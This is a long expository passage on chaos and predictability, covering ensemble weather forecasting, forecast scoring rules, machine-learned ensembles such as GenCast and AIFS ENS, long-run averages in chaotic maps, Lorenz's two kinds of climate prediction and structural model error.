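Suppose *n* instruments measure the same starting value, each with an independent error of typical size δ₀. Some readings are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel, and the average has a typical error of δ₀/√n. With this smaller error, the horizon formula gives

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ√n/δ₀)

which is longer than the horizon from one measurement by ln(√n)/λ. For 100 measurements √n is 10, and the gain is 2.3 Lyapunov times. Gaining another 2.3 takes 10,000 measurements, and a third gain of the same size takes a million.

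Averaging 100 measurements extends a prediction of a pinball's path by less than two bounces, and a prediction of the Earth's position by about ten million years. Zhang's team estimated a gain of at most five days for weather forecasts, but forecasters would have to measure the whole atmosphere 100 times to get it.

The calculation also assumes that the instruments' errors are independent. If every thermometer reads 0.1 degrees too high, the average is also 0.1 degrees too high, however many thermometers there are.

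### Why the average of an ensemble beats a single forecast

An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts started from slightly different states, or made with different models, to represent the forecaster's uncertainty. The idea grew out of a 1969 proposal by the meteorologist Edward Epstein to calculate directly how the probabilities of different weather states change over time. According to Du (1997), this calculation is practical only for very simple models, and an ensemble is a finite approximation to it. Leith (1974) worked out how much a forecaster gains by drawing several starting states at random from those that fit the observations, running the model from each, and averaging the results.

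The gain is easiest to calculate for a time so far ahead that the starting state no longer matters. The actual weather and the weather in each forecast are then independent draws from climatology, the long-run distribution of weather. Let σ² be the variance of this distribution.

1. A single forecast differs from the long-run mean with variance σ², and so does the real weather. The two are independent, so their variances add, and the expected squared error is 2σ².
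2. The average of N independent forecasts differs from the long-run mean with variance of only σ²/N. Its expected squared error is σ² + σ²/N, or σ²(1 + 1/N).
3. As N grows, the error approaches σ², which is the error of someone who forecasts the long-run mean every day.

Suppose that the noon temperature in a city typically differs from the average for the date by 4 degrees. At a range where forecasts contain no information about the particular day, a single forecast has a typical error of 5.7 degrees and the mean of 50 forecasts has an error of 4.04 degrees. Averaging nearly halves the squared error, and ten forecasts are enough to achieve nine tenths of that reduction. But averaging helps this much only because a single forecast is worse than the average for the date, which has an error of 4 degrees. The mean of the forecasts has become nearly identical to that average, which forecasters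 call climatology.

Averaging also gains little in the first days of a forecast, for a different reason. A weather service starts its main forecast from its best estimate of the weather, and starts each ensemble member from that estimate plus a deliberate error. While these errors are small, they grow in proportion to their size, so they cancel in the average, which stays close to the main forecast. The average improves on the main forecast only once the errors are too large to grow proportionally.

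Averaging therefore helps most at ranges in between. Leith calculated that with the observations then available, it would considerably improve wind forecasts two to five days ahead. With the satellite observations he hoped would be available in the 1980s, it would help most at six to ten days. He attributed much of the improvement to filtering. The individual forecasts are similar in their large weather systems but differ in their small ones, so averaging keeps the large systems and smooths out the small ones.

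An artificial case shows why flattening lowers the error. Suppose a forecaster knows that 10 millimetres of rain will fall on exactly one of ten towns, but not which one. A forecast that picks a town at random will be wrong nine times in ten. Each wrong pick adds a squared error of 100 for the town where it rains and another 100 for the town where rain was forecast, so the expected squared error over all the towns is 180. The average of many such forecasts is 1 millimetre everywhere. Its squared error is 81 for the wet town and 1 for each of the nine dry ones, which makes 90, or half as much. This average has the smallest expected squared error of any forecast, even though the forecaster knows that light rain will not fall on all ten towns.

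Beucler and colleagues attribute the smooth maps that many neural networks produce to the same double penalty. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible futures, even without an ensemble.

### Two valleys

The marble released at the top of the ridge is a still simpler case. If it is equally likely to settle in a valley ten metres to either side, its average resting place is the crest, where it will not stay. Forecasting the crest gives a squared error of 100 square metres every time. Forecasting either valley gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 400 the other half, so the average is 200, twice that of the crest.

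An average can mislead even when the possible outcomes form a single cluster. On 19 July 2022, temperatures in England passed 40 °C for the first time on record. In *Sonny-ENS*, Cheon (2026) started a small machine-learned ensemble from the weather five days earlier. Over England and northern France, the 51 forecasts ranged from 4.1 to 12.1 degrees above normal and averaged 7.7. The actual figure was 9.35, so the average was too cool. Some of the forecasts were hot enough, and someone planning for the heat needed to know about those.

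The same is true of most decisions. If a barrier costs £10 and would prevent £100 of damage in the left valley, it is worth putting up whenever the chance of the marble rolling left exceeds 10 per cent. We can estimate this chance by counting the ensemble members that roll left, but not from their average position. An ensemble is therefore more useful for forecasting probabilities than for producing a single averaged forecast.

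### How to score a forecast of probabilities

A single day's weather can't show whether a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain was right. But over many days with that forecast, it should rain on about 30 per cent of them. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called *calibration*.

A forecaster can be calibrated without any skill. In a place where it rains on 30 days in 100, a forecaster who says 30 per cent every day is perfectly calibrated. A forecast also needs *sharpness*, which is how concentrated its probabilities are. Forecasters should aim at "maximising the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration", a phrase that *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) quotes from earlier statisticians.

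The *Brier score* measures both qualities together. It is the average of (p − o)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Here are three forecasters over the same 100 days.

| Forecast | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | Rain on 30 of 100 days | 0.21 |
| 15% on 80 days, 90% on 20 days | Rain on 12 of the 80 and 18 of the 20 | 0.12 |
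| 0% on the same 80 days, 100% on the same 20 | Rain on 12 of the 80 and 18 of the 20 | 0.14 |

*Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard way to split this score into parts. The starting point is 0.21, the score for always stating the long-run frequency. Telling wetter days from drier ones lowers the second and third forecasters' scores by 0.09 each. Claiming a certainty that the record doesn't support then adds 0.02 to the third forecaster's score.

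For a quantity such as temperature, meteorologists mostly use the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. For an ensemble it is the average distance between the members and what happened, minus half the average distance between pairs of members:

CRPS = mean |xᵢ − y| − ½ mean |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are members of the ensemble and *y* is the outcome, and lower is again better. Suppose half the members are in each valley. Whichever valley the marble ends up in, half the members are right and half are 20 metres off, so the first term is 10 metres. Two members picked at random are also 10 metres apart on average, so the second term is 5 metres, and the score is 5 metres. For a single forecast the second term is zero, and, as *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) notes, the score is just the size of the error. Forecasting the crest scores 10 metres, and naming a valley scores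 0 or 20, which also averages 10. The crest does better than a guessed valley under squared error, but under this score they are equal, and the ensemble does better than both.

The CRPS is also *proper*, meaning that forecasters can never expect to improve their score by stating something other than what they believe. Suppose a forecaster has measured the marble's position and has good reason to give the left valley an 80 per cent chance. Stating 80 per cent gives an expected score of 3.2 metres. Claiming certainty would worsen it to 4 metres, and stating 50 per cent would worsen it to 5. The Brier score is proper too.

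Forecasters also check an ensemble's spread against its error. In an ideal ensemble, the real outcome is statistically indistinguishable from another member. If the members have variance *s*², the mean squared error of their average should be *s*²(1 + 1/N), by the same algebra as before. Forecasters divide the spread by the error, after correcting for the 1/N, and the ratio should be 1. A lower ratio means the members are too much alike and the forecast is overconfident. With 50 members, the outcome should also fall outside the ensemble's range in 2 cases out of 51 on average.

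An ensemble can pass both checks without having any skill. Fifty weather maps drawn at random from the same time of year in past years would pass, because the real map is one more draw from the same collection.

### Physical and machine-learned ensembles

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and its American counterpart began running ensembles routinely in 1992. The European centre's physics-based ensemble, ENS, now has 50 perturbed members and forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Its starting states include disturbances chosen to grow as fast as possible, and the model's physics changes slightly at random during each run. For many years ENS was the standard that developers of other ensembles tried to match.

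GenCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, was the first machine-learned ensemble to clearly beat the European Centre's ensemble. It starts with random noise and refines it into a weather map for 12 hours later, guided by the two preceding maps. Each member starts from different noise. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compared 50 members of each system over 2019. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS in 97.2 per cent of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Its largest gains, of 10 to 30 per cent, were mostly in the first three to five days. Both ensembles had about the right spread. GenCast's individual maps stayed sharp for all 15 days, while their average was slightly blurred after one day and much more blurred after 15.

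Price and colleagues also trained a version of the network that gives only one forecast for each starting state, and made an ensemble by perturbing the starting states. This ensemble was consistently overconfident. That would be expected if small errors grow too slowly in such networks, as Selz and Craig found for Pangu-Weather. GenCast avoids the problem by adding new randomness at every step.

Training with a score such as the CRPS rewards a network for having the right spread, whatever produces it. The spread can therefore be right even if the network reproduces the butterfly effect poorly, as Chen and colleagues reported of GenCast and other learned ensembles. Cheon examined the spread in his own network, which varies its forecasts only by switching off random parts of itself at each step. He found that most of the randomness entered in the tropics. Over three days, the spread in the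 pressure pattern then grew about fourfold near 50° north, where storms develop, and by only half at the equator.

DeepMind's next system, FGN, makes its ensemble members by feeding 32 random numbers into the network at each step. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests on the weather of 2023, FGN's CRPS was on average 6.5 per cent better than GenCast's. FGN predicted the positions of tropical cyclones three days ahead about as accurately as GenCast did two days ahead.

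FGN's training scored each place separately, and as Beucler and colleagues point out, correct probabilities for every place don't guarantee correct probabilities for combinations of places. If two wind farms each have an even chance of a calm day, the chance that both are calm could be anything from zero to one half, and a power company needs to know the actual figure. FGN still did well on combinations, beating GenCast by 8.7 per cent on averages over regions of various sizes. Alet and colleagues suspect this is because the same 32 numbers affect the whole map, which makes it hard for the network to vary one place independently of its neighbours.

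### What the weather services find

The European centre has run a learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, alongside its physical one since 1 July 2025. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that in the centre's tests the learned ensemble's medium-range errors were typically 5 to 15 per cent smaller than the physical ensemble's. For rain, the improvement was about 10 per cent, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra lead time. The learned ensemble predicted the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately but made them too weak. *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, by Lang and Magnusson, adds that its spread was too large for many variables, probably because it used starting disturbances from the physical ensemble, which has larger errors.

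The physical ensemble has also improved. Its November 2024 upgrade raised its upper-air scores more than any other upgrade since 2011. Comparisons with the ENS of 2019 or 2022 therefore overstate the current lead of learned ensembles.

The network does less well when forecasts are tested against weather stations. Kocsis and Baran compared the two European ensembles' wind forecasts with measurements at 9,246 stations around the world between July and November 2025. The physical ensemble was substantially better at every lead time from one to 15 days. Lang and Magnusson had also found it better for wind at stations, although the centre's advisory committee judged the network better for wind, especially over Europe. The committee noted that the network gains most over flat land. Its grid points are about 31 kilometres apart, against 9 for the physical model, so it represents hills and coasts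 in less detail, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Kocsis and Baran then corrected both ensembles statistically, using each ensemble's recent errors. This removed most of the gap, and the remaining difference was significant mainly at short lead times. Much of the network's disadvantage was therefore a systematic error that a weather service can correct, which is less serious than failing to predict which days will be windy.

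The European centre, ECMWF, introduced a second version of AIFS ENS on 12 May 2026, together with a new version of its physical model. It had to change both at once because the networks start from the physical system's estimate of the current weather. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the new estimates increased the old networks' temperature errors by up to 20 per cent. Further training on the new estimates removed nearly all of this increase.

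Combining physical and learned ensembles can work better than choosing between them. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues tested temperature forecasts for sites in the United Kingdom from November 2024 to January 2025. The Met Office's regional ensemble, with grid points 2.2 kilometres apart, beat the European network for the first four days and lost to it on the fifth. A blend that gave the better of the two a weight of 80 per cent beat both on all five days. The team used the test results to choose which system got the larger weight. A forecaster could not do this, but it could have mattered only around the time when the network overtook the regional ensemble. A blend of the European centre's physical and learned ensembles did less well because the two make similar errors, and averaging removes only the errors that forecasts don't share.

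### How much skill is left after ten days

Cheon's tests are the most convenient for judging how much averaging contributes, because he scored single forecasts and ensembles in the same way. His system also needs little computing. Its three small networks took 2.7 days of computing on one graphics processor to train, and it makes 51 forecasts of 15 days each in about 69 seconds. Over the first ten days of forecasts from 2022, its CRPS was on average 8.3 per cent better than that of ENS. FGN's was another 6.3 per cent better.

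For 2020, Cheon also compared anomaly correlations, averaged over seven variables and the first ten days. The average of his learned ensemble scored 0.022 higher than the average of ENS, a physical ensemble, and 0.080 higher than the European centre's best single forecast. Averaging ENS therefore gained about 0.058 over the single forecast, more than twice the further gain from replacing ENS with the learned ensemble. For the pressure pattern at about five kilometres, the average of Cheon's ensemble still scored 0.67 on day ten, above the conventional limit of 0.6. But anomaly correlation, like squared error, scores smooth maps better, so part of the gain from averaging comes from leaving out detail.

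Smoothing does not help in estimating the probabilities of extremes. Cheon's ensemble gave the chance that a value would be among the highest 5 per cent for the place and month. In the table, a Brier score of 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for always stating 5 per cent.

| Extreme, 2022 | Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure at about 5 km | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| High temperature near the ground | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

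The scores for the first days are somewhat better than they would have been in real time, because Cheon started his forecasts from a reanalysis, which includes observations made up to nine hours after the starting time. When he used the estimates that forecasters had at the time, the CRPS on the first day was 9 to 14 per cent worse. After day ten the difference was less than 1.5 per cent, so the choice of starting state explains little of the low scores in the last column.

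## When are long-run averages predictable, and when do they fail too?

As a weather forecast reaches further ahead, its ensemble average drifts towards climatology. Forecasters can use climatology at long range only because the weather's long-run statistics are fairly steady from one decade to the next. Chaos does not guarantee this steadiness. Some chaotic systems have long-run averages that can be predicted to two decimal places, but in others the average depends on the starting state, takes millions of steps to settle, or never settles.

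### Steady statistics from an unpredictable path

The *logistic map* replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then repeats the step on the result. Ecologists use it as a simple model of an animal population, where x is the population as a fraction of its largest possible size. Suppose the true starting number is 0.300 but a forecaster believes it is 0.301. After ten steps, the true number is 0.04 and the forecast is 0.62.

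This is the doubling map after a change of variable. If we write x as sin²(πθ), with θ between 0 and 1, then 4x(1 − x) equals sin²(2πθ), so each step doubles θ. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore about 0.69 per step, as before. The same substitution gives the long-run statistics.

1. If θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, it is still equally likely to lie anywhere after doubling. The matching distribution of x therefore stays the same from step to step. Mathematicians call this an *invariant distribution*.
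2. Its density is 1/(π√(x(1 − x))), which is highest near the two ends. The number spends about 20 per cent of its time below 0.1, another 20 per cent above 0.9, and only 6 per cent between 0.45 and 0.55.
3. The average of sin² over a full turn is 1/2 and the average of sin⁴ is 3/8. The mean of x is therefore 1/2, and its variance is 3/8 − 1/4, or 1/8.
4. Two numbers equally far above and below 1/2 have the same successor. Successive values are therefore uncorrelated, even though each one completely determines the next. An average over *n* steps has a standard error of √(1/8)/√n, or 0.354/√n.

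The standard error of the average is about 0.035 for 100 steps and 0.0035 for 10,000. Someone who knows nothing about the starting number can predict with 95 per cent confidence that a 10,000-step average will lie between 0.493 and 0.507.

The average settles at the same value from almost every start because the logistic map is *ergodic*, meaning that its possible states cannot be divided into parts, each with a positive probability, that paths never leave. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in such a system, the long-run fraction of time a path spends in any region equals the probability that the invariant distribution gives to that region. His theorem allows exceptions, such as a path that starts at 0.75, which the logistic map sends to itself, but a starting point picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

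Predicting long-run averages in many systems with friction requires a stronger guarantee, because their paths approach an *attractor*, a smaller set of states on which the long-run motion takes place. For the marble in the bowl, the attractor is the single state of rest at the bottom. For Lorenz's three equations, it is an intricate set with no volume, so a state picked at random has zero probability of lying on it. A theorem about almost every state on the attractor therefore need not apply to any state that a forecaster starts from. For this reason, Werndl (2009), in *What are the new implications of chaos for unpredictability?*, looks for a *physical measure*, a distribution that matches the long-run behaviour of almost every path that starts near the attractor. Mathematicians have proved that Lorenz's equations have one. The equations treat the two directions of circulation alike, so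 the fluid spends half its time turning each way.

A system can have steady averages without chaos. Suppose each step adds √2 − 1 (about 0.414) to a number and keeps only the fractional part. Errors in the starting number never grow, and the number's long-run average is still 1/2.

### Lorenz's two kinds of prediction

Suppose the logistic map x → 4x(1 − x/K) describes the fish population of a lake that can hold at most K fish. The long-run mean is then K/2, so enlarging the lake to raise K from 1,000 to 1,100 raises the mean population from 500 to 550. Anyone who knows the rule can predict this effect, even though an ordinary fish count is too imprecise to predict the population 50 years ahead.

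Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first concerns the order of events, such as whether the next century will be colder than this one. The second concerns how the statistics would differ under other conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. It becomes a forecast of what will happen only if someone also predicts that the carbon dioxide will double.

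Later authors use the terms more broadly. In *Reservoir Computing as a Tool for Climate Predictability Studies* (2021), predictability of the first kind depends on starting a forecast from the right state, and predictability of the second kind depends on knowing how climate responds to outside influences. Some physicists use "second kind" differently. In *The predictability problem in systems with an uncertainty in the evolution law*, it refers to errors in the equations.

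The seasons are the most familiar success of the second kind. In January we can't forecast the weather in Paris on 14 July, but we know that July will be warmer because the northern hemisphere will receive more sunlight. Carbon dioxide also changes the planet's heat budget. Doubling its concentration initially reduces the heat escaping to space by almost four watts per square metre, whatever the weather, and the planet warms until it again loses as much heat as it absorbs. How much it warms depends on clouds, ice and water vapour, which models may represent wrongly.

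*Response theory* gives a way to calculate such effects. For a small outside influence f, the change in an average at time t is approximately

ΔA(t) ≈ Σ G(s) × f(t − s)

where G(s) is the effect that one unit of the influence has after s years. Modellers can estimate G from many runs under one scenario, then predict the average under another scenario without running the model again. Lucarini (2015), in *Predicting Climate Change using Response Theory*, tested the theory on global temperature and rainfall and on their geographical patterns, and concluded that statistical mechanics is a good framework for predicting climate change.

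### How much chance remains in a climate projection

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines climate statistically, as the mean and variability of quantities such as temperature over a period, traditionally 30 years (quoted in Science of Doom's *Natural Variability and Chaos Four The Thirty Year Myth*, 2014). Lorenz thought no single period was right, since farmers care about decades and people who study ice ages care about millennia.

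An average over a finite period still depends partly on random weather. In the enlarged lake, the population varies from year to year by almost 400 fish, so even a 100-year average has a standard error of nearly 40, and the rise of 50 fish would be hard to detect.

Even with a perfect model, a region's warming over a few decades can be hard to predict, because natural variation doesn't fully average out. Suppose a region's yearly temperature has a natural standard deviation of about 1 °C, and the model gives an expected warming of 1 °C between two 20-year periods. If the years were independent, each 20-year average would have a standard error of 0.22 °C, and the difference between them would have a standard error of 0.32 °C. But warm years tend to come together. Hasselmann (1976), in *Stochastic climate models*, noted that climate records vary more strongly at lower frequencies, from monthly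 changes down to cycles of a million years. If successive years have a correlation of 0.3, and the correlation fades steadily as the gap between years grows, 20 years are equivalent to only about 11 independent ones. The standard error of the difference is then 0.43 °C, and the 95 per cent range for the actual warming is about 0.2 to 1.8 °C.

Climate modellers measure this spread by running one model many times with the same greenhouse gases and slightly different starting states. Clara Deser and colleagues ran a model 40 times this way in a 2012 study. They estimated that at least half of the disagreement among different models about climate trends up to 2060 came from internal variability, which a better model could not remove.

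Global averages vary less than regional ones because warm and cold regions partly cancel. Science of Doom's *Ghosts of Climates Past Part Two Lorenz* (2013) cites a 100-year simulation by James Hansen and colleagues in which nothing outside the climate system changed. The yearly global temperature had a standard deviation of 0.11 °C, yet it changed by about 0.4 °C within one 20-year period. Two decades of warming were therefore not enough by themselves to prove an outside cause. A reader's comment on the same post quotes a 1991 paper in which Lorenz accepted that climate models could supply the missing estimate of natural variability, provided the observed warming had not been used to build or tune them.

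### More than one possible climate

Lorenz called a system *transitive* if its laws and outside conditions lead to only one set of long-run statistics. If two or more sets are possible, the system is *intransitive*, and its starting state determines which one occurs. Intransitivity is more generally called *multistability*. Both types of system occur in laboratory experiments that imitate the flow of air between the tropics and the poles, using a rotating pan of water heated at the rim and cooled at the centre.

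A small change makes the logistic map intransitive. The new map covers numbers from −1 to 1, applying the original rule to each number's size and keeping its sign. A path that starts above zero has a long-run average of 1/2, and one that starts below zero has an average of −1/2.

In the signed logistic map, a forecaster can predict the long-run statistics by knowing only whether the starting number is above or below zero. The claim in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) that nobody can reliably predict the statistics of multistable chaos is therefore too strong. Prediction becomes unreliable when the starting number is too close to zero for the forecaster to tell its sign, as with the marble on the ridge.

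But the boundary between two outcomes can be much rougher than a ridge. For many systems, the fraction of doubtful cases is proportional to *e*^α, where *e* is the measurement error and α is a number between 0 and 1. For the ridge, α is 1, so a tenfold improvement in measurement removes nine tenths of the doubtful cases. If α is 0.1, the same improvement removes only about a fifth, and removing half requires measurements about a thousand times as precise. *Rough basin boundaries in high dimension* (2020) examines a slow system with two lasting states that is disturbed slightly by a fast, chaotic one, much as weather disturbs climate. In the extreme case where the fast system's errors grow enormously faster than the slow system's, α falls to 0, and better measurement no longer helps predict which of the two states the slow system will end up in.

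Lorenz came to doubt that the real climate is intransitive. In *Can chaos and intransitivity lead to interannual variability?* (1990), he argued that even if summer could have two lasting patterns, the changing seasons would break up whichever one had formed. His very simple model of the westerly winds was chaotic under permanent winter, but under permanent summer it had two possible patterns, one with weak oscillations and one with strong oscillations. When the seasons alternated, some summers had weak oscillations and others had strong ones.

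The 1975 paper also describes systems that are *almost intransitive*. They have only one set of statistics in the very long run, but can keep one pattern for a long time before switching to another. The signed logistic map behaves like this if its sign also flips whenever the number's size exceeds 0.9999975, which happens about once in a thousand steps. Its long-run average is then zero, but a 100-step average is usually close to either 1/2 or −1/2, and even a 10,000-step average has a standard error of about 0.16. Reducing the error to 0.0035 takes about 20 million steps, 2,000 times as many as the ordinary logistic map needs.

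Lorenz concluded from such systems that a climate that is easier to predict in the first sense is harder to predict in the second. Someone who knows the current sign can forecast the next 100-step average well. But a researcher who wants to know how a changed rule would affect the long-run average must run the model through many flips, because one pattern does not represent the system's full behavior. Slow parts of the climate system, such as the ocean, have the same effect. Their slowness also makes some forecasts easy. Lorenz remarked that it is almost certain that the next ice age will not have begun a century from now.

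Lorenz suggested in *Nondeterministic Theories of Climatic Change* that a weather pattern lasting a whole season could leave behind unusual ocean temperatures or extra snow, which could then influence the air for much longer. In 1975 he reported a conjecture that glacial and interglacial periods are two patterns of an almost intransitive climate. Most researchers now think that slow changes in the Earth's orbit largely set the timing of the ice ages, though the climate's own dynamics affect how it responds.

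### Drifting conditions and tipping points

An invariant distribution requires a fixed rule and fixed conditions. If a region warms steadily by 0.02 °C a year, the average of the past 30 years describes the climate of about 15 years ago and is 0.3 °C too cool for today. A longer average would reduce the random error but increase the lag. Drótos and colleagues (2015) therefore define climate by an ensemble of paths that differ only in their starting states. The ensemble's distribution of states in one year gives that year's climate, without averaging over decades. The real climate follows only one path, so in practice the ensemble has to come from a model.

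Gradual drift can still be predictable if its cause is. The harder case is a *tipping point*, a threshold in some outside condition beyond which the system leaves its old pattern for a very different one. A standard example is the equation

dx/dt = x − x³ + c

where c is the outside condition. When c is 0, the system can rest at −1 or at 1. Suppose that it rests at −1 and c rises slowly.

| Outside condition c | Resting state | Forecast from the response at c = 0 |
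|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | −0.85 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.81 |
| 0.39 | 1.16 | −0.81 |

The lower resting state disappears when c passes about 0.385, and the system moves to the upper one. It stays near the upper state even if c returns to 0.38, and leaves only when c falls below −0.385. Response theory works well for small changes but does not predict this jump. Close to the tipping point, the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. This slowing can serve as a warning, but a sudden change in conditions may leave no time for it.

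In chaotic systems, the statistics can also change abruptly many times as a parameter varies. If the 4 in the logistic map becomes 3.82, the numbers still wander irregularly. At 3.83 they settle into a cycle of three values, about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. A forecaster who had studied the map at 3.82 would have little reason to expect this.

### Averages that settle slowly or never

Even with one lasting pattern and fixed conditions, a sample average can be unreliable if rare values are large enough to dominate it. In one such *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of an event larger than s is s^(−1.5) for any s above 1. The mean size is 3, but the variance is infinite, and the typical error of an average over *n* independent events shrinks like 1/n^(1/3) instead of 1/√n. One more decimal place of accuracy therefore takes 1,000 times as many events instead of 100. If the exponent is 1 or less,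 there is no finite mean, and the average tends to keep growing as the sample grows.

Over a wide range, the number of earthquakes that release more than a given energy falls roughly as that energy to the power −2/3. The mean energy is finite only because faults have a limited size. One very large earthquake can release more energy than decades of smaller ones, so a record without one gives far too low an average.

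Heavy tails can arise in a simple deterministic system too. Suppose each step replaces a number y with (y − 1/y)/2. Then x = 1/(1 + y²) follows the logistic map exactly. The long-run average of x is 1/2, and 10,000 steps are enough to estimate it to within about 0.0035. But y has no long-run average. In 10,000 steps we should expect about one value beyond ±6,000, which alone shifts the average by more than half a unit. The next values are about a half, a quarter and an eighth as large, and together they shift the average by about as much again. Even after a million steps, the average varies about as widely as a single value. The probabilities are steady, though, and y lies between −1 and 1 half the time. A forecaster can therefore predict the median of y and the chance of an extreme value, but not its average over many steps.

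A long-run average can also fail to settle when no value is extreme. This happens under the doubling map if the starting number's binary digits are one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. The fraction of steps spent in the lower half is about two thirds at the end of each long block of 0s and about one third at the end of the next block of 1s, and it swings between these values forever. This is consistent with Birkhoff's theorem because such starting numbers are exceptional.

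In an example that Floris Takens credited to Rufus Bowen, the running average never settles for a whole region of starting states. The system has two resting points, each of which attracts paths from some directions and repels them in others. Two paths connect these points in a closed loop, and every path that starts inside the loop, except at the centre, spirals outwards towards it. Each lap brings the path closer to the resting points, where it moves very slowly, so each stay near a resting point is longer than the last by a fixed factor. The running average therefore keeps swinging back and forth as the path moves between the two points.

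Mathematicians call this *historic behaviour*. The example isn't chaotic, and its path is usually easy to predict, because the system will probably still be near the same resting point tomorrow. Small random disturbances would limit how long each stay lasts, so a real system could follow the pattern only for a while. In 2008 Takens asked whether historic behaviour could also occur in systems less carefully arranged than Bowen's. In 2017 Shin Kiriki and Teruhiko Soma found examples arbitrarily close to every member of a large family of systems. Franz Hofbauer and Gerhard Keller proved in 1990 that the logistic map also has averages that fail to settle if certain other constants replace its 4. Mikhail Lyubich later proved that a constant picked at random has zero probability of being one of them.

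### Werndl on what is new in chaos

Many non-chaotic systems are also hard to predict, so philosophers have asked whether chaotic systems are unpredictable in a distinctive way. Werndl answers that they are, because in a chaotic system every sufficiently distant past event is approximately irrelevant to the probability of a present one.

She bases this on *mixing*, a property stronger than ergodicity. In a mixing system, any bundle of starting states eventually spreads evenly over all the possible states, like a drop of ink in a glass of water. Let A be an event n steps ago, such as a measurement of the state, and let B be an event now. Mixing means that for any margin ε above zero there is some number of steps after which

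|p(B given A) − p(B)| < ε

always holds. Suppose that an observer finds the number in the logistic map between 0.300 and 0.301. Without this measurement, the chance that a later number is below 0.1 is about 20 per cent. Ten steps after the measurement, the chance is 48 per cent. From step 16 onwards it always stays within one percentage point of what it would have been without the measurement. An instrument a thousand times as precise delays this to about step 26.

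The system that adds 0.41421356… at each step is ergodic but not mixing. Someone who knows its starting number to within a thousandth still knows its number to within a thousandth after a million steps.

Werndl rejects four other accounts of what is new.

- David Miller and Mark Stone held that no starting accuracy, however good, keeps the error in a chaotic system small forever. But this is also true of a number that grows by 10 per cent at each step, and of some regular motions that stay within bounds, such as idealised planets that circle the Sun at slightly different speeds.
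- Many physicists point to rapid or exponential error growth within a short time. The growing number has that too, and in Lorenz's equations there are regions where errors shrink for a while, since the Lyapunov exponent is only a long-run average.
- The philosopher Peter Smith emphasised the combination of large-scale order and small-scale disorder, since paths reliably approach the attractor but are unpredictable once on it. Chaotic billiards have no attractor, however, and some non-chaotic systems show the same combination.
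- Joseph Ford defined chaos by the algorithmic complexity of its paths, roughly the length of the shortest program that could reproduce them. Other philosophers had already shown that many systems without sensitivity to the starting state meet this condition.

Werndl's objections count against the claim that some feature is shared by all chaotic systems and absent from all others. They are weaker against the more modest claim that forecasts usually fail because errors grow quickly. She accepts that errors grow quickly more often in chaotic systems than in others.

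Werndl's answer depends on defining chaos as mixing. If we accept that definition, her conclusion is little more than the definition restated in terms of probability, so critics have challenged the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it would count much linear behaviour as chaotic, and prefers a definition that includes exponential error growth. It also cites systems in which islands of regular motion lie among chaotic regions, so that the system as a whole isn't mixing. Werndl answers the second objection by applying her definition to each chaotic region separately. But she concedes that mathematicians have proved mixing only in small parts of such regions, and otherwise relies on computer experiments.

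Mixing alone doesn't determine how long "sufficiently distant" is. In the signed logistic map whose sign flips about once in a thousand steps, a measurement accurate to within a thousandth is almost useless for predicting the size of the number after 16 steps, but the sign stays predictable for much longer. It has a 91 per cent chance of being the same after 100 steps and a 57 per cent chance after 1,000. Knowing the starting sign still shifts the forecast probability by more than one percentage point for nearly 2,000 steps.

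## What if the model is wrong as well as the data?

An ensemble of starting states accounts only for uncertainty about the system's present state. The forecaster moves every member forward with the same equations, so if those equations are slightly wrong, every member has the same error, and running more members does not correct it. *Structural model error* is an error in the equations themselves, rather than in the starting state or the value of a constant. *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, by Bradley, Frigg and colleagues, argues that such ensembles deal well with some kinds of uncertainty but do not help with structural model error.

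Every practical model leaves something out, so it has some structural error. The *faithful model assumption*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, is the belief that a model's possible states and histories correspond to those of the real system. People who hold it can mistake claims about the model for claims about the world. The encyclopedia's entry on chaos casts doubt on whether the assumption is adequate for nonlinear models, in which effects are not proportional to their causes.

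### An ensemble that misses the truth

The forecaster's model in the earlier example doubles a number but leaves out the 0.01 that the true system adds at each step. The true starting number is 0.137. The forecaster correctly places it between 0.1365 and 0.1375 and fills that range with ensemble members.

| Step | Range covered by the ensemble | True number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1365 to 0.1375 | 0.137 |
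| 3 | 0.092 to 0.100 | 0.166 |
| 6 | 0.736 to 0.800 | 0.398 |
| 8 | 0.944 to 1, and 0 to 0.200 | 0.622 |
| 10 | everything | 0.518 |

At steps 3, 6 and 8, the forecaster assigns zero probability to what actually happens. The forecast does harm during this period because it is precise but wrong. By step 10 the ensemble covers the whole range, so the forecast is no longer wrong, but it is useless.

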